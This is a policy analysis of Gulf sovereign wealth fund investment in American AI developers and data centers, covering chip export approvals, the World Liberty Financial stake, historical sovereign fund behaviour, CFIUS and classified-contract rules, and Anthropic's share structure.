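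The firmest figure for chip deliveries comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. There appears to be no public total for G42, Humain or Stargate UAE. The figure of half a million chips for the Gulf is a quota, not a count of deliveries.

### World Liberty Financial

Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Trump founded with his sons and the sons of Steve Witkoff, now his Middle East envoy. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both MGX and G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss (2026) for *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

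Polskie Radio (2026), summarizing the Journal, reports that $187 million went to Trump entities and $31 million to Witkoff's relatives. Weiss found that the two men who signed for Tahnoon also hold senior positions at G42. CNN reports that two officers of Tahnoon's companies joined World Liberty's board.

MGX separately used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty couldn't spend the money, because it has to keep reserves to redeem the coins. But the issuer of such a coin usually keeps the interest on the reserves, which at 4% would be $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (August 2026) relayed a Journal report that Tahnoon and co-investors also hold 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank.

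Those involved deny any link to chips. World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any such claim was "100% false", and told CNN that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale. The White House points out that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. The trust may keep him from running the company, but he can still profit from it. In November 2026, Trump confirmed that he co-owns the firm but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

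The public record shows that Tahnoon's side paid, that the president's family benefited, and that chip approvals followed, but not that any official approved chips because of the payment. Five senior Democratic senators treated that as an open question in a June 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and asked for hearings where officials would testify under oath about what they knew of the payments. Several of the senators may soon be able to call those hearings themselves, once Democrats control the Senate.

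Some evidence suggests that this wasn't a simple trade. G42 was left out of the first licenses, which came nine months after the sale. It later got its approval on the same day as Humain, and Qatar has since been promised far more chips. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar has a known stake in World Liberty. But they aren't a clean comparison, because Qatar gave the US government a Boeing 747 for Trump's use and the Trump Organization has licensed its name to projects in both countries. The UAE also got the best terms of the three.

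The usual protections for a company with foreign shareholders would not have helped here, because none of the money went to an AI company. An allied project could write perfect terms for its Gulf investors, and someone in the White House might still favor their governments.

### Five channels of influence

An investor state could influence a project in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

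| Channel | How it works | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | The fund votes its shares or sits on the board | Stakes in the leading AI companies appear small; no Gulf fund is known to sit on OpenAI's or Anthropic's board | Weak |
| Information | The fund sees finances and plans early | Large private investors usually do; no known misuse | Weak, but misuse would be hard to detect |
| Hope of a next investment | The company avoids offending a fund it may need again | Amodei expected this; companies' behavior is mixed | Moderate |
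| Chip licenses | The state offers investment and asks Washington for chips | Part of the May 2025 agreement | Strong |
| Hosting compute | The state controls the land, the power and access to the building | American companies have billions of dollars of equipment there; no known threats | Strong that the power exists, none that the UAE has used it |

The influence that Gulf investors gain from a company's hope of further investment is the hardest benefit to judge. Amodei warned in a 2025 memo that this hope would give them some soft power over Anthropic. Of the three developers that MGX has backed, OpenAI and xAI are on the July 2026 list of companies that can bring chips into the UAE without a license, but Anthropic is not. Taking MGX's money therefore evidently doesn't oblige a company to build there, although Anthropic could still rent capacity from Amazon or Google, which are on the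 list.

This channel also weakens once a company has other sources of money. Anthropic was much easier to pressure in 2025 than it has been since its listing. A new project with no revenue would be at least as easy to pressure as Anthropic was in 2025.

### The case against Gulf clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against building in the Gulf in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worried that a host government could use its control of the building to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or could seize the data center when the race to AGI became close. He argued that even an unspoken threat of seizure would give the host leverage, much as Gulf oil producers had over the United States in the 1970s.

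His argument applies much more to hosting compute than to owning shares, because a fund with 2% of Anthropic can't seize anything. It applies to the Abu Dhabi campus even if nobody trains a frontier model there, because serving customers from a data center normally means keeping a copy of the model in it. Encryption and guards make stealing that copy harder, but the host has years to try.

Other critics worry about who will rent the chips. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports fears that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. A Chinese company wouldn't need to smuggle chips if it could use them remotely. The UAE agreement provides for checks on who uses the compute, and the Qatari one also has requirements on remote access. Both depend on inspectors identifying who is behind a customer's account.

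In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) notes that the paper never mentions that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of the company. Biddle's charge of a double standard is fair, and Amodei had more or less conceded it in his memo.

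The paper's silence about the Gulf could be tact toward a shareholder, or it could just reflect a focus on China. It isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi influences what Anthropic does. Biddle describes the paper as a "full-throated embrace of data center nationalism", which is an odd position for a company controlled by a country that wants to host American data centers.

### Does the Gulf really have spare power?

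Defenders of the deals argue that the Gulf has spare electricity and builds quickly, while American data centers wait for the grid. They are right about the American delays. In 2024 the main utility in northern Virginia warned that new large data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection, and buyers of large gas turbines have also faced waits of several years.

The Emirati half is weaker. The 5 GW campus would use nearly as much power as the UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, can produce (5.6 GW). Homes and factories already use that electricity, so the UAE has to build more power plants too. One of its projects combines solar panels and batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027, at a cost of about $6 billion. That is fast, but the cost is about twice what McKinsey assumes for a gigawatt of generation and transmission.

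The UAE campus hasn't clearly been faster to build either. Abilene's first buildings were running about 15 months after Crusoe broke ground. Stargate UAE planned to have its first 200 MW running in 2026, up to 19 months after the announcement. The Emirati builders also had to wait for American chip licenses, which spare power could not speed up.

American developers are getting around the grid by burning gas on site. Aschenbrenner predicted this, calculating that gas from the shale fields around Pennsylvania and Ohio could power clusters of well over 100 GW. The gas plant for OpenAI's Ohio campus fits his prediction, but the campus won't start operating until 2028. A project that needed compute before then might get it somewhat sooner in the Gulf.

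Even if building in the Gulf were much faster, that would be a reason to build there rather than to sell shares to its funds. An American company could rent a data center in Abu Dhabi without having MGX as a shareholder, and vice versa.

### Would refusal have helped Huawei?

The Trump administration sees the UAE deal as a way to keep China out of the Middle East, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. The G42 case supports this view, since the company removed Chinese equipment to get American chips.

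But Huawei couldn't have met the UAE's demand in 2025. That June, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them in China. The UAE wanted 500,000 better chips. If the US had refused to sell, Abu Dhabi would have had far less compute for several years. Huawei's output is growing, so the argument that it could replace American suppliers is stronger for chips the Gulf will buy in 2028 than for those it bought in 2025.

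A refusal could also have pushed the UAE toward China on other matters, such as ports, weapons and phone networks. This risk is harder to measure, and the war with Iran made it more important.

### What the war with Iran changed

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which attacked Gulf states in response. In early March Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The war showed that a host country's enemies are at least as much of a danger to a data center as the host itself, which critics had mostly worried about. At Epoch's prices, a 1 GW site puts $44 billion of equipment within range of fairly cheap drones.

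The industry has carried on despite the Iran conflict. In October, Nvidia said its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia sells the chips and doesn't own the buildings, so it has less to lose than its customers. The risk may be tolerable for a data center that serves ordinary customers, because the operator can move their work elsewhere, but a project that put its main training cluster in the region could be delayed by months.

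The war also helped the UAE in Washington. The July 2026 rule cites the country's "key role" in the American operation, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the easier chip access as a reward for military help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the easier access to American strategy toward Iran. If these reports are right, the UAE got its best chip terms at least partly because it was a useful wartime ally, which weakens both the claim that investment bought those terms and the claim that World Liberty did.

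### Who has leverage over whom?

Washington has most of the leverage because it controls chip exports. The UAE can invest in other American companies, but it has no substitute for Nvidia's chips and needs Washington's permission each time it replaces them. A Gulf data center that lost access to new chips in 2027 would be far behind the frontier by 2030.

Washington can also change the rules quickly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and required licenses for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Some members of Congress want to go further. Hancock reports a push to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill.

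The UAE has leverage because Americans would lose something by refusing it. Microsoft plans to invest $15.2 billion in the country, and OpenAI and Oracle expect to rent Stargate UAE. These companies would lose money if Washington cut off the chips, and they would probably lobby against it, as would AI companies hoping for more investment from MGX. The US military also wants help against Iran, and the president's family has a business partner in Abu Dhabi. Together, these interests could easily delay a response to an unproven security breach, though none of them would outweigh a serious one.

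The July rule reduced some American leverage by dropping the license requirement, though only temporarily for G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it. To keep it, they must apply again or become "U.S. companies" by then, a term the rule doesn't define. Washington will gain a lot of control if the term requires a new board, American managers and regular inspections, but if registering in Delaware is enough, G42 will have permanent access to American chips under the same owner.

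## How have sovereign funds behaved as shareholders and in crises?

Gulf funds have owned shares in frontier AI companies for only a few years, nearly all of them boom years. But sovereign funds have invested in other industries for decades, and economists have studied thousands of those investments. The closest precedent for an allied project that needs a lot of equity quickly is the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008, when sovereign funds put about $31 billion into three American banks.

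### What share prices show

Most studies measure the abnormal return on a company's shares when a fund's purchase becomes public. This is the actual return minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a stock rises 3% on a day when the market's movement implies a 2% rise, the abnormal return is 1%. A positive abnormal return suggests that investors think the new shareholder will make the company more valuable, or knows something good about it.

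*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 purchases of listed shares by 19 sovereign funds with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. The average abnormal return was 0.84% for the sovereign purchases and 4.82% for the private ones. Much of the gap arose because sovereign funds buy into larger and more profitable companies. After adjusting for such differences, a discount of 1.31 percentage points remained, or more than $60 million per purchase. Over the next three years, profitability and sales growth also fell at the companies sovereign funds had bought into, relative to those private investors had bought into.

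The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat or when a politically controlled fund bought a large stake. Norway's fund showed no negative effects, and Fotak concluded that governments should judge funds individually, according to the University at Buffalo (2015). On the study's scale of political control, from 0 to 3, the Norwegian and Kuwaiti funds score 0, Singapore's two funds score 1, Mubadala scores 2.5 and Qatar's QIA scores 3. MGX is too new to be included, but it would presumably score near the top because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss) also found a deeper discount for funds from non-democratic countries.

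Other studies were more favorable. Kotter and Lel's *Friends or Foes?* (2008) found an average abnormal return of 2.1% over two days for 163 announcements of fund investments, and no significant change in the companies' profitability, growth or governance over three years. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta's *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (2010) examined 227 purchases and 45 sales, and found that share prices rose when funds bought and fell when they sold. The gain increased with stake size up to a point and then shrank, perhaps because a large shareholder can monitor managers but a very large one can take value for itself. The paper also found signs that the funds monitored or influenced slightly more than half of the companies.

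Bortolotti and his colleagues reply that share prices rise after almost any large institutional purchase, so the fair comparison is with a private buyer. That seems right, and it makes the discount the best estimate of how investors see sovereign shareholders.

The same study found that funds took a board seat after only 6.7% of their foreign purchases, compared with 29.5% for private investors. The funds took one after 30.3% of their purchases at home.

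### What share prices miss

None of this settles whether an investor state would influence an AGI project. Bortolotti and colleagues observe companies' share prices and accounts, but not how the companies are run. They also leave out unlisted companies. OpenAI is still unlisted, and Anthropic was unlisted when most of the sovereign money came in. Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues (2022) complain in *The corporate governance consequences of small shareholdings* that most research has looked at company value and overlooked the funds' role in governance.

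A bigger problem is that a fund's influence can cost a company too little to affect its share price. Mubadala announced in 2009 that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric (GE). A year later the two companies set up a finance venture with equal contributions, partly to develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector. Bortolotti and colleagues regard the venture as a favor in return for the investment. If they are right, a fund with almost no votes got a very large company to serve its government's plans, at a cost too small to move GE's shares much.

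A sovereign fund's influence could even raise a company's share price. If the fund's government gives the company contracts, shareholders gain, but the company comes to depend on that government. *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (2011) considers political connections as one possible reason why some large sovereign stakes in American companies beat the market. If a fund learned a developer's research secrets, the other shareholders might lose nothing.

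### Politics and where funds invest

Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), in *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment*, modeled first whether a fund invests in a country and then how much. Funds were more likely to invest in countries with which their governments had weaker relations, though relations mattered less for the amount. Private companies that invest abroad tend to do the opposite, so the researchers suspect that the funds have partly non-financial motives. For example, a government might use its fund to repair a poor relationship.

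*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined how investments varied with who made the decisions, using 2,662 investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds that involved politicians were much more likely to invest at home. They also favored industries with high share prices relative to earnings, and those valuations tended to fall over the following year. Funds that used outside managers tended to invest in industries with lower valuations, which then did better over the following year.

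The study can't prove that the politicians caused this, because a government that wants to develop its economy may both appoint politicians and invest at home. Still, the pattern suggests that a politically run fund may pay a high price for an AI project's shares in a boom, which helps the project, and then be less willing to buy when its own country needs the money.

### The bank investments of 2007 and 2008

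By late 2007, mortgage losses had left Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley short of capital. Within about two months, six sovereign funds agreed to invest in them: the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Singapore's GIC and Temasek, the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), the Korea Investment Corporation (KIC) and the China Investment Corporation (CIC).

| Bank | Fund | Amount | Main terms | How the fund fared |
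|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | ADIA | $7.5 billion | 11% a year, then forced conversion into shares at $31.83 or more | Lost most of it; the shares were trading at about $4 when conversion began |
| Citigroup | GIC | $6.9 billion | 7% a year, convertible | Made $1.6 billion on the half it sold in 2009 |
| Citigroup | KIA | $3 billion | 7% a year, convertible | Sold for $4.1 billion in 2009 |
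| Merrill Lynch | Temasek | About $5 billion | Shares at $48, with price protection | Sold in early 2009 at an estimated loss of over $3 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | KIC and KIA | $2 billion each | 9% a year, then conversion | The shares they received had lost most of their value by early 2009 |
| Morgan Stanley | CIC | $5 billion | 9% a year, then forced conversion | Shares worth about 60% of the price at conversion in 2010 |

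The funds accepted very little control over the banks. None took a board seat, and most of their investments carried no ordinary voting rights until they converted into shares. ADIA agreed to keep its Citigroup stake below 5% and stay out of management. No evidence has emerged that any of the six funds influenced a bank's lending or misused its information, though few people would have been in a position to notice.

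Temasek's price protection mattered more than voting rights would have. If Merrill sold new shares for less than $48 within a year, it had to compensate Temasek. In July 2008 Merrill needed capital again and sold shares at $22.50, so it owed Temasek $2.5 billion. Temasek reinvested that in Merrill and added $0.9 billion. A clause like this makes a company reluctant to raise money just when it should. An AI project would be especially exposed because it would have to replace its chips every few years.

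The Citigroup investors fared differently because of their contracts. In 2009 GIC and KIA could exchange their holdings for shares at $3.25, while ADIA remained bound to a much higher price. ADIA claimed in arbitration that Citigroup had misled it, and lost.

### Did the banks need the money?

From October 2008 the US Treasury put $45 billion into Citigroup and $10 billion into Morgan Stanley. It provided another $10 billion for Merrill through Bank of America, which had agreed to buy it. The total of $65 billion was about twice what the sovereign funds had supplied, and at first the Treasury charged only 5% a year. So the American government could replace the funds' capital at a lower price.

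But Congress didn't authorize that money until almost a year after ADIA's investment. The banks needed another source in the meantime, and they had several. Citigroup could have stopped paying dividends, which came to around $11 billion in 2007, more than ADIA invested. It also sold more than $10 billion of securities to ordinary investors in the spring of 2008. Under the test of need, the sovereign money was probably a convenience for Citigroup. It was fast, it let the bank keep paying dividends, and it may have delayed a larger rescue it needed anyway.

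Lehman Brothers shows the danger of needing a state investor. In the summer of 2008 it was negotiating with the state-owned Korea Development Bank, while Korean regulators urged caution. On September 9, Lehman's shares fell 45% on news that the talks had failed. It filed for bankruptcy six days later.

Sovereign funds mostly bought stakes in banks early in the financial crisis, before the worst losses. When Morgan Stanley was in serious trouble in fall 2008, it raised new equity privately from Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank. The main exception was Barclays, which raised billions of pounds from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi in October 2008 because it didn't want the British government as a shareholder. Barclays paid 14% a year on part of that money.

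Barclays also agreed to pay Qatari entities £322 million in fees that year under separate contracts. A jury acquitted three former executives of fraud. But Britain's financial regulator found that the bank should have told its shareholders about the fees and fined it £40 million, and Barclays dropped its challenge to the fine in 2024. Anyone checking the terms of a sovereign investment in an AGI project would therefore need to see every contract between the two sides.

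### Dubai Ports World

American politicians had reacted very differently to Gulf money in 2006. DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, bought the British firm P&O for $6.8 billion. P&O ran terminals at six American ports, including New York and Miami. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, had cleared the deal, but members of both parties in Congress objected once they heard about it. They pointed out that two of the September 11 hijackers were Emirati.

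President Bush promised to veto any law that blocked the purchase. Supporters noted that the Coast Guard and customs officers, not the terminal operators, handled port security, and that the UAE already hosted US Navy ships. On March 8 a House committee voted 62–2 against the deal anyway, and DP World gave up the American terminals the next day. It later sold them to an arm of the American insurer AIG.

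Less than two years later, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) bought a stake in Citigroup, America's largest bank, with little protest. Senator Charles Schumer, who had led the campaign against the ports deal, welcomed the investment. ADIA would not run the bank, Citigroup was in trouble, and many of its jobs were in Schumer's state.

A worried member of Congress would see an AGI project as more like a port than a bank. A passive stake would be easier to defend than a data center run by a Gulf company, but the next Congress has a reason to object to either because of the attention on World Liberty Financial. A project could receive CFIUS approval, spend the investor's money, and then have to find a new owner for the shares quickly.

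### The Santiago Principles

The bank investments drew attention to sovereign funds, and the funds wanted to avoid new restrictions. In March 2008 Abu Dhabi and Singapore agreed with the US Treasury that their funds would invest for commercial, not geopolitical, reasons. That October a larger group of funds published the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary rules written with help from the International Monetary Fund.

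Principle 19 commits a fund to seek the best financial return for the risk it takes. If anything else affects its decisions, the fund should disclose it publicly. Principle 20 is closer to the main worry about AI. Under it, a fund should not seek or take advantage of privileged information, or improper influence by its government, when it competes with private investors.

Nobody enforces the code, and funds assess their own compliance. Mubadala and ADIA hosted the 2025 annual meeting of the forum that promotes it, according to IFSWF's *What Happened in Abu Dhabi?* The UAE's agreement with Washington ties investment in the United States to chips, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Principle 19, but the code would allow this if the funds disclosed it.

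### Is sovereign money patient?

Sovereign funds have no depositors who can demand their money back, and usually no pensions to pay. The IFSWF calls its members' money "patient capital". The bank investments give that claim mixed support. Temasek sold its Merrill stake, which had become Bank of America shares, near the bottom of the market. KIA and GIC took profits on Citigroup within two years. CIC kept its Morgan Stanley stake and invested another $1.2 billion in the bank in 2009.

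Governments can also take the money back in an emergency. By common estimates, Kuwait spent more than half of its foreign investments on the war and rebuilding after Iraq invaded in 1990. When oil prices fell in 2015, Saudi Arabia's central bank withdrew tens of billions of dollars from foreign asset managers.

A fund that sells its shares doesn't take cash out of the company. If Temasek sold its Anthropic shares, Anthropic would keep any money Temasek had paid it for new shares. The sale might push the share price down, and Anthropic would lose a likely buyer for its next issue. So a project should care more about whether a fund will buy new shares in a slump than about whether it will hold the ones it has.

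### Gulf funds during the 2026 war

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, severely tested the Gulf's finances. Oil reached $120 a barrel in March, according to Zawya's *Iran war and AI boom drive wild ride on global markets*. But Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, so the high price helped only countries that could still deliver their oil. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that avoid the strait, while Qatar and Kuwait depend on it. The World Bank forecast that the economies of Qatar and Kuwait would shrink by more than 5%, Harici reports.

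The funds kept investing despite the Iran conflict. The five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, according to Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's*. Only Qatar's QIA slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter, which is unsurprising because Qatar couldn't ship its gas. It still took part in Anthropic's funding round that May.

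Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, almost half of it in the United States (Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026)). The consultancy Global SWF forecasts $136 billion for the full year (Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026)). The funds would have to invest about 50% more in the second half than in the first to reach that total. A few very large deals can determine whether they do. Three of the funds were planning to put about $24 billion into Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, more than the rough estimate of what four sovereign funds have invested in Anthropic.

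Saudi Arabia's PIF is the clearest case of a fund turning inward. It held $12 billion of US-listed shares in four companies at the end of March, according to EnterpriseAM's *Tale of two funds*, down from a peak of about $56 billion in 2021. Semafor attributes the selling to lower oil prices and vast spending commitments at home, and PIF had planned its narrower strategy before the fighting started, so the war didn't cause most of the decline. PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said the fund would not cut its international commitments but admitted that the war added pressure to change some priorities (Financial Times' *How the Iran war put billions of Gulf-backed dealmaking in doubt*).

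PIF's retreat would do little harm to an AI project that never expected Saudi money. But it shows that a fund of almost $1 trillion can have little to invest abroad, because about 80% of its portfolio is now domestic. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* points out that not every fund is in this position. ADIA, with $1.1 trillion, has almost no domestic investments, so shifting to domestic investment would be a major change for it.

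Abu Dhabi's Mubadala raised $1.2 billion in March by selling shares in the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and another $1.9 billion later at more than twice the price, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. The later sale looks like ordinary profit-taking, and Mubadala still owns 73% of the company. The reason for the March sale is less clear. Mubadala may have wanted cash in the first weeks of the war, or it may have planned the sale months earlier.

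Headlines that Mubadala was increasing its American holdings at the time are also misleading. The value of its US-listed shares rose by $3.0 billion in the first quarter because GlobalFoundries' share price rose, not because the fund invested new money. Its GlobalFoundries stake alone gained $3.1 billion, according to data in Blarkad's *Mubadala Investment Co PJSC* (2026).

Still, the $3.1 billion of sales is small beside the $26.2 billion that Mubadala had invested worldwide by early October. About 44% of its portfolio is in the United States (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). The fund's reported size is $385 billion, so its US holdings are worth roughly $170 billion.

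MGX kept buying throughout, including Anthropic shares in May and November. Dina reports that it was also exploring a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, a data center company in Singapore. This activity is weaker evidence about Abu Dhabi's own finances than it seems, because MGX had just raised money from outside investors.

The war was also a fairly easy test for AI investors. World stock markets lost $9 trillion in March but had more than recovered by the time of Zawya's report, and demand for AI shares was strong for most of the year. The Gulf funds have not yet had to choose between supporting their own economies and putting more money into an AI company whose value is falling.

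## On what terms could a project take the money and keep control?

A fund that is passive in a boom may not stay passive when its government wants something, so a project should rely more on the terms it signs than on the investor's record. American law provides some of those terms, and the project has to write the rest.

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government offers $8 billion for 8% of the American company that will run an allied AGI project. Two sets of rules apply, one for foreign investment in general and one for firms that do classified work.

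### What triggers a CFIUS review

CFIUS is the committee that cleared the Dubai ports deal. Under the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020), it can examine purchases that could give a foreigner control of an American business and smaller foreign investments in sensitive businesses.

Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, an investor can have control with only a "dominant minority" of the votes, whether or not it uses that power. An 8% stake would rarely give an investor control unless it came with other rights, such as a veto over the budget.

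A smaller stake in a sensitive business is reviewable only if it gives the investor access to unpublished technical information, a seat on the board or the right to observe its meetings, or a say in decisions about the business's technology other than by voting shares. A business is sensitive if it works with critical technology or infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on a large number of Americans. A frontier developer almost certainly qualifies. In an example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer and may send someone to observe board meetings, and that right alone makes the investment reviewable.

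Without such rights, the 8% stake would be exempt from CFIUS review. CFIUS exempts purchases of 10% or less of the votes, but only if they are purely passive. In an example from the rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, an investor stops being passive just by negotiating the right to appoint a director.

### When a state investor must file

Most filings are voluntary, though CFIUS can open a review itself. Congress requires some state investors to file, but eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets high thresholds. A single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor, and the investor must be buying at least 25% of the votes in the American business. The invented fund meets only the 49% test. A quarter of Anthropic would cost $375 billion at its listing price, more than seven times MGX's $49 billion fund, so this rule will almost never apply to a state investor in a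 leading AI company.

For a fund run by a managing partner, the 49% test applies to ownership of that partner, regardless of who supplied the money. If Abu Dhabi owns at least 49% of the partner running MGX's fund, having outside investors therefore wouldn't exempt MGX.

A separate rule, which is more likely to apply, requires the parties to file at least 30 days before closing if the investment is reviewable and the American business makes critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. A developer that designs its own AI chips might well meet the technology condition. The fine for not filing can be as large as the value of the deal.

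| The 8% stake comes with | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares and nothing else | No, if it is truly passive | No |
| A board observer | Yes | Only if the technology needs an export license |
| Access to unpublished research | Yes | Only if the technology needs an export license |
| An option that later takes it to 25% of the votes | Yes, at the latest when the fund uses the option | Yes, before the fund reaches 25% |
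| An American fund manager and no technical access | Normally no | No |

The last row covers limited partners in American funds. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign investor can sit on a fund's advisory board without making the investment reviewable, if certain conditions are met. The investment loses this exemption if the investor receives technical information about the company.

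To avoid both review and influence, a project can therefore offer plain shares and nothing else. But CFIUS would then have no say, and nobody outside the project would check that the fund was passive. A project should probably file anyway, since a full review normally takes three to four months and a data center takes years to build.

### The fast track

The Trump administration wants to speed up these reviews for friendly investors. Its February 2025 investment policy encouraged investors from allied and partner countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). In May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, which lets a fund submit information about itself before it has a deal to file.

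CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* reports that the Treasury began piloting its Known Investor Program in mid-2025. The Treasury chose a few investors for their geographic diversity and how often they file with CFIUS, and it keeps their names confidential. It published its proposal for the full program on February 9, 2026 (Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026)). Under the proposed criteria described in Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, a fund would need a history of CFIUS filings, a clean compliance record, and few ties to adversary countries through its owners, managers, staff or suppliers.

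Those criteria favor Singapore's GIC and the older Gulf funds over MGX, which was founded only in 2024 and shares a chairman with G42, a company with a history of Chinese ties. The fast-track pilot would save the hypothetical fund a few weeks at most, because it speeds up a review without replacing it. The pilot's secrecy is a bigger concern, because Congress may learn that a Gulf fund is in it only after the fund has bought into an AI project. The Dubai ports deal went wrong in roughly this way.

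### Holding classified contracts with foreign owners

An AGI project would probably handle classified information, if only about threats to its own security. The government would then apply the foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) standard to determine whether a foreign interest could influence the firm in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work.

A firm needs an agency to sponsor it for a clearance. It then fills in a form about its foreign ties, including foreign directors, large foreign debts, any foreign customer that supplies 5% or more of its revenue, and any foreigner who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares. The firm would therefore report the invented fund's 8% stake even if the shares carried no votes, whereas CFIUS might never see it.

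What the firm must do next depends on how much power the foreign owner has:

- **No right to a director:** The board passes a resolution that names the owner and bars it from classified information. This would normally be enough for a passive 8% stake.
- **A right to a director, but no control:** The firm signs a security control agreement. Cleared American directors oversee security, and the government can inspect compliance.
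- **Control:** The firm signs a special security agreement, which limits its access to the most sensitive secrets, or the owner hands its votes to cleared Americans under a proxy agreement or voting trust.

The CFIUS rules waive the critical technology filing when a foreign investor holds its stake through a cleared company that operates under one of these agreements.

FOCI rules have a serious gap for this purpose, because they protect classified information and commercial model weights usually aren't classified. A company can also put its classified work in a cleared subsidiary and run the rest of the business normally, so the weights could sit in the part of the company where the rules barely apply. To close this gap, a project would have to extend the same restrictions to its weights and research by contract, or member governments would have to classify them.

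### How Anthropic separates money from votes

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which have no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and financial investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
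| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Zinner reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders decide the general vote because their single Class F share always carries more votes than all Class A shares combined.

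*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new shares can't dilute Class F. This is the feature an allied project most needs, because a 20 GW project has to raise $176 billion a year, and under ordinary rules its founders would lose some control each time it sold shares. If the member governments held a share like Class F, they could raise any amount and still outvote everyone else.

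No public document lists which share class each sovereign fund holds. MGX must hold some Class A shares, because it bought in the November listing, which sold only Class A. GIC and Qatar's QIA probably hold Class A too. Both bought in three private rounds as financial investors, and the filing describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Because of the word "primarily", the description doesn't rule out that either fund holds Class N.

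The sovereign funds probably have votes, but too few to affect the outcome, because the founders would win every vote without GIC or MGX. Class N makes up about a third of the company, counting Amazon, Google, the other private buyers and Anthropic's own charitable fund. GIC's 1% of the company would then be about 1.5% of Class A and 0.8% of the general vote. MGX's stake, if it is around 1.5% of the company, would carry 1.1% of that vote.

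There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Class F also disappears once the number of founders still at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. In either case, the Class A holders would decide the general vote, and MGX would have about 2.3% of it. The trust would still elect four directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, but no outside shareholder gets that power.

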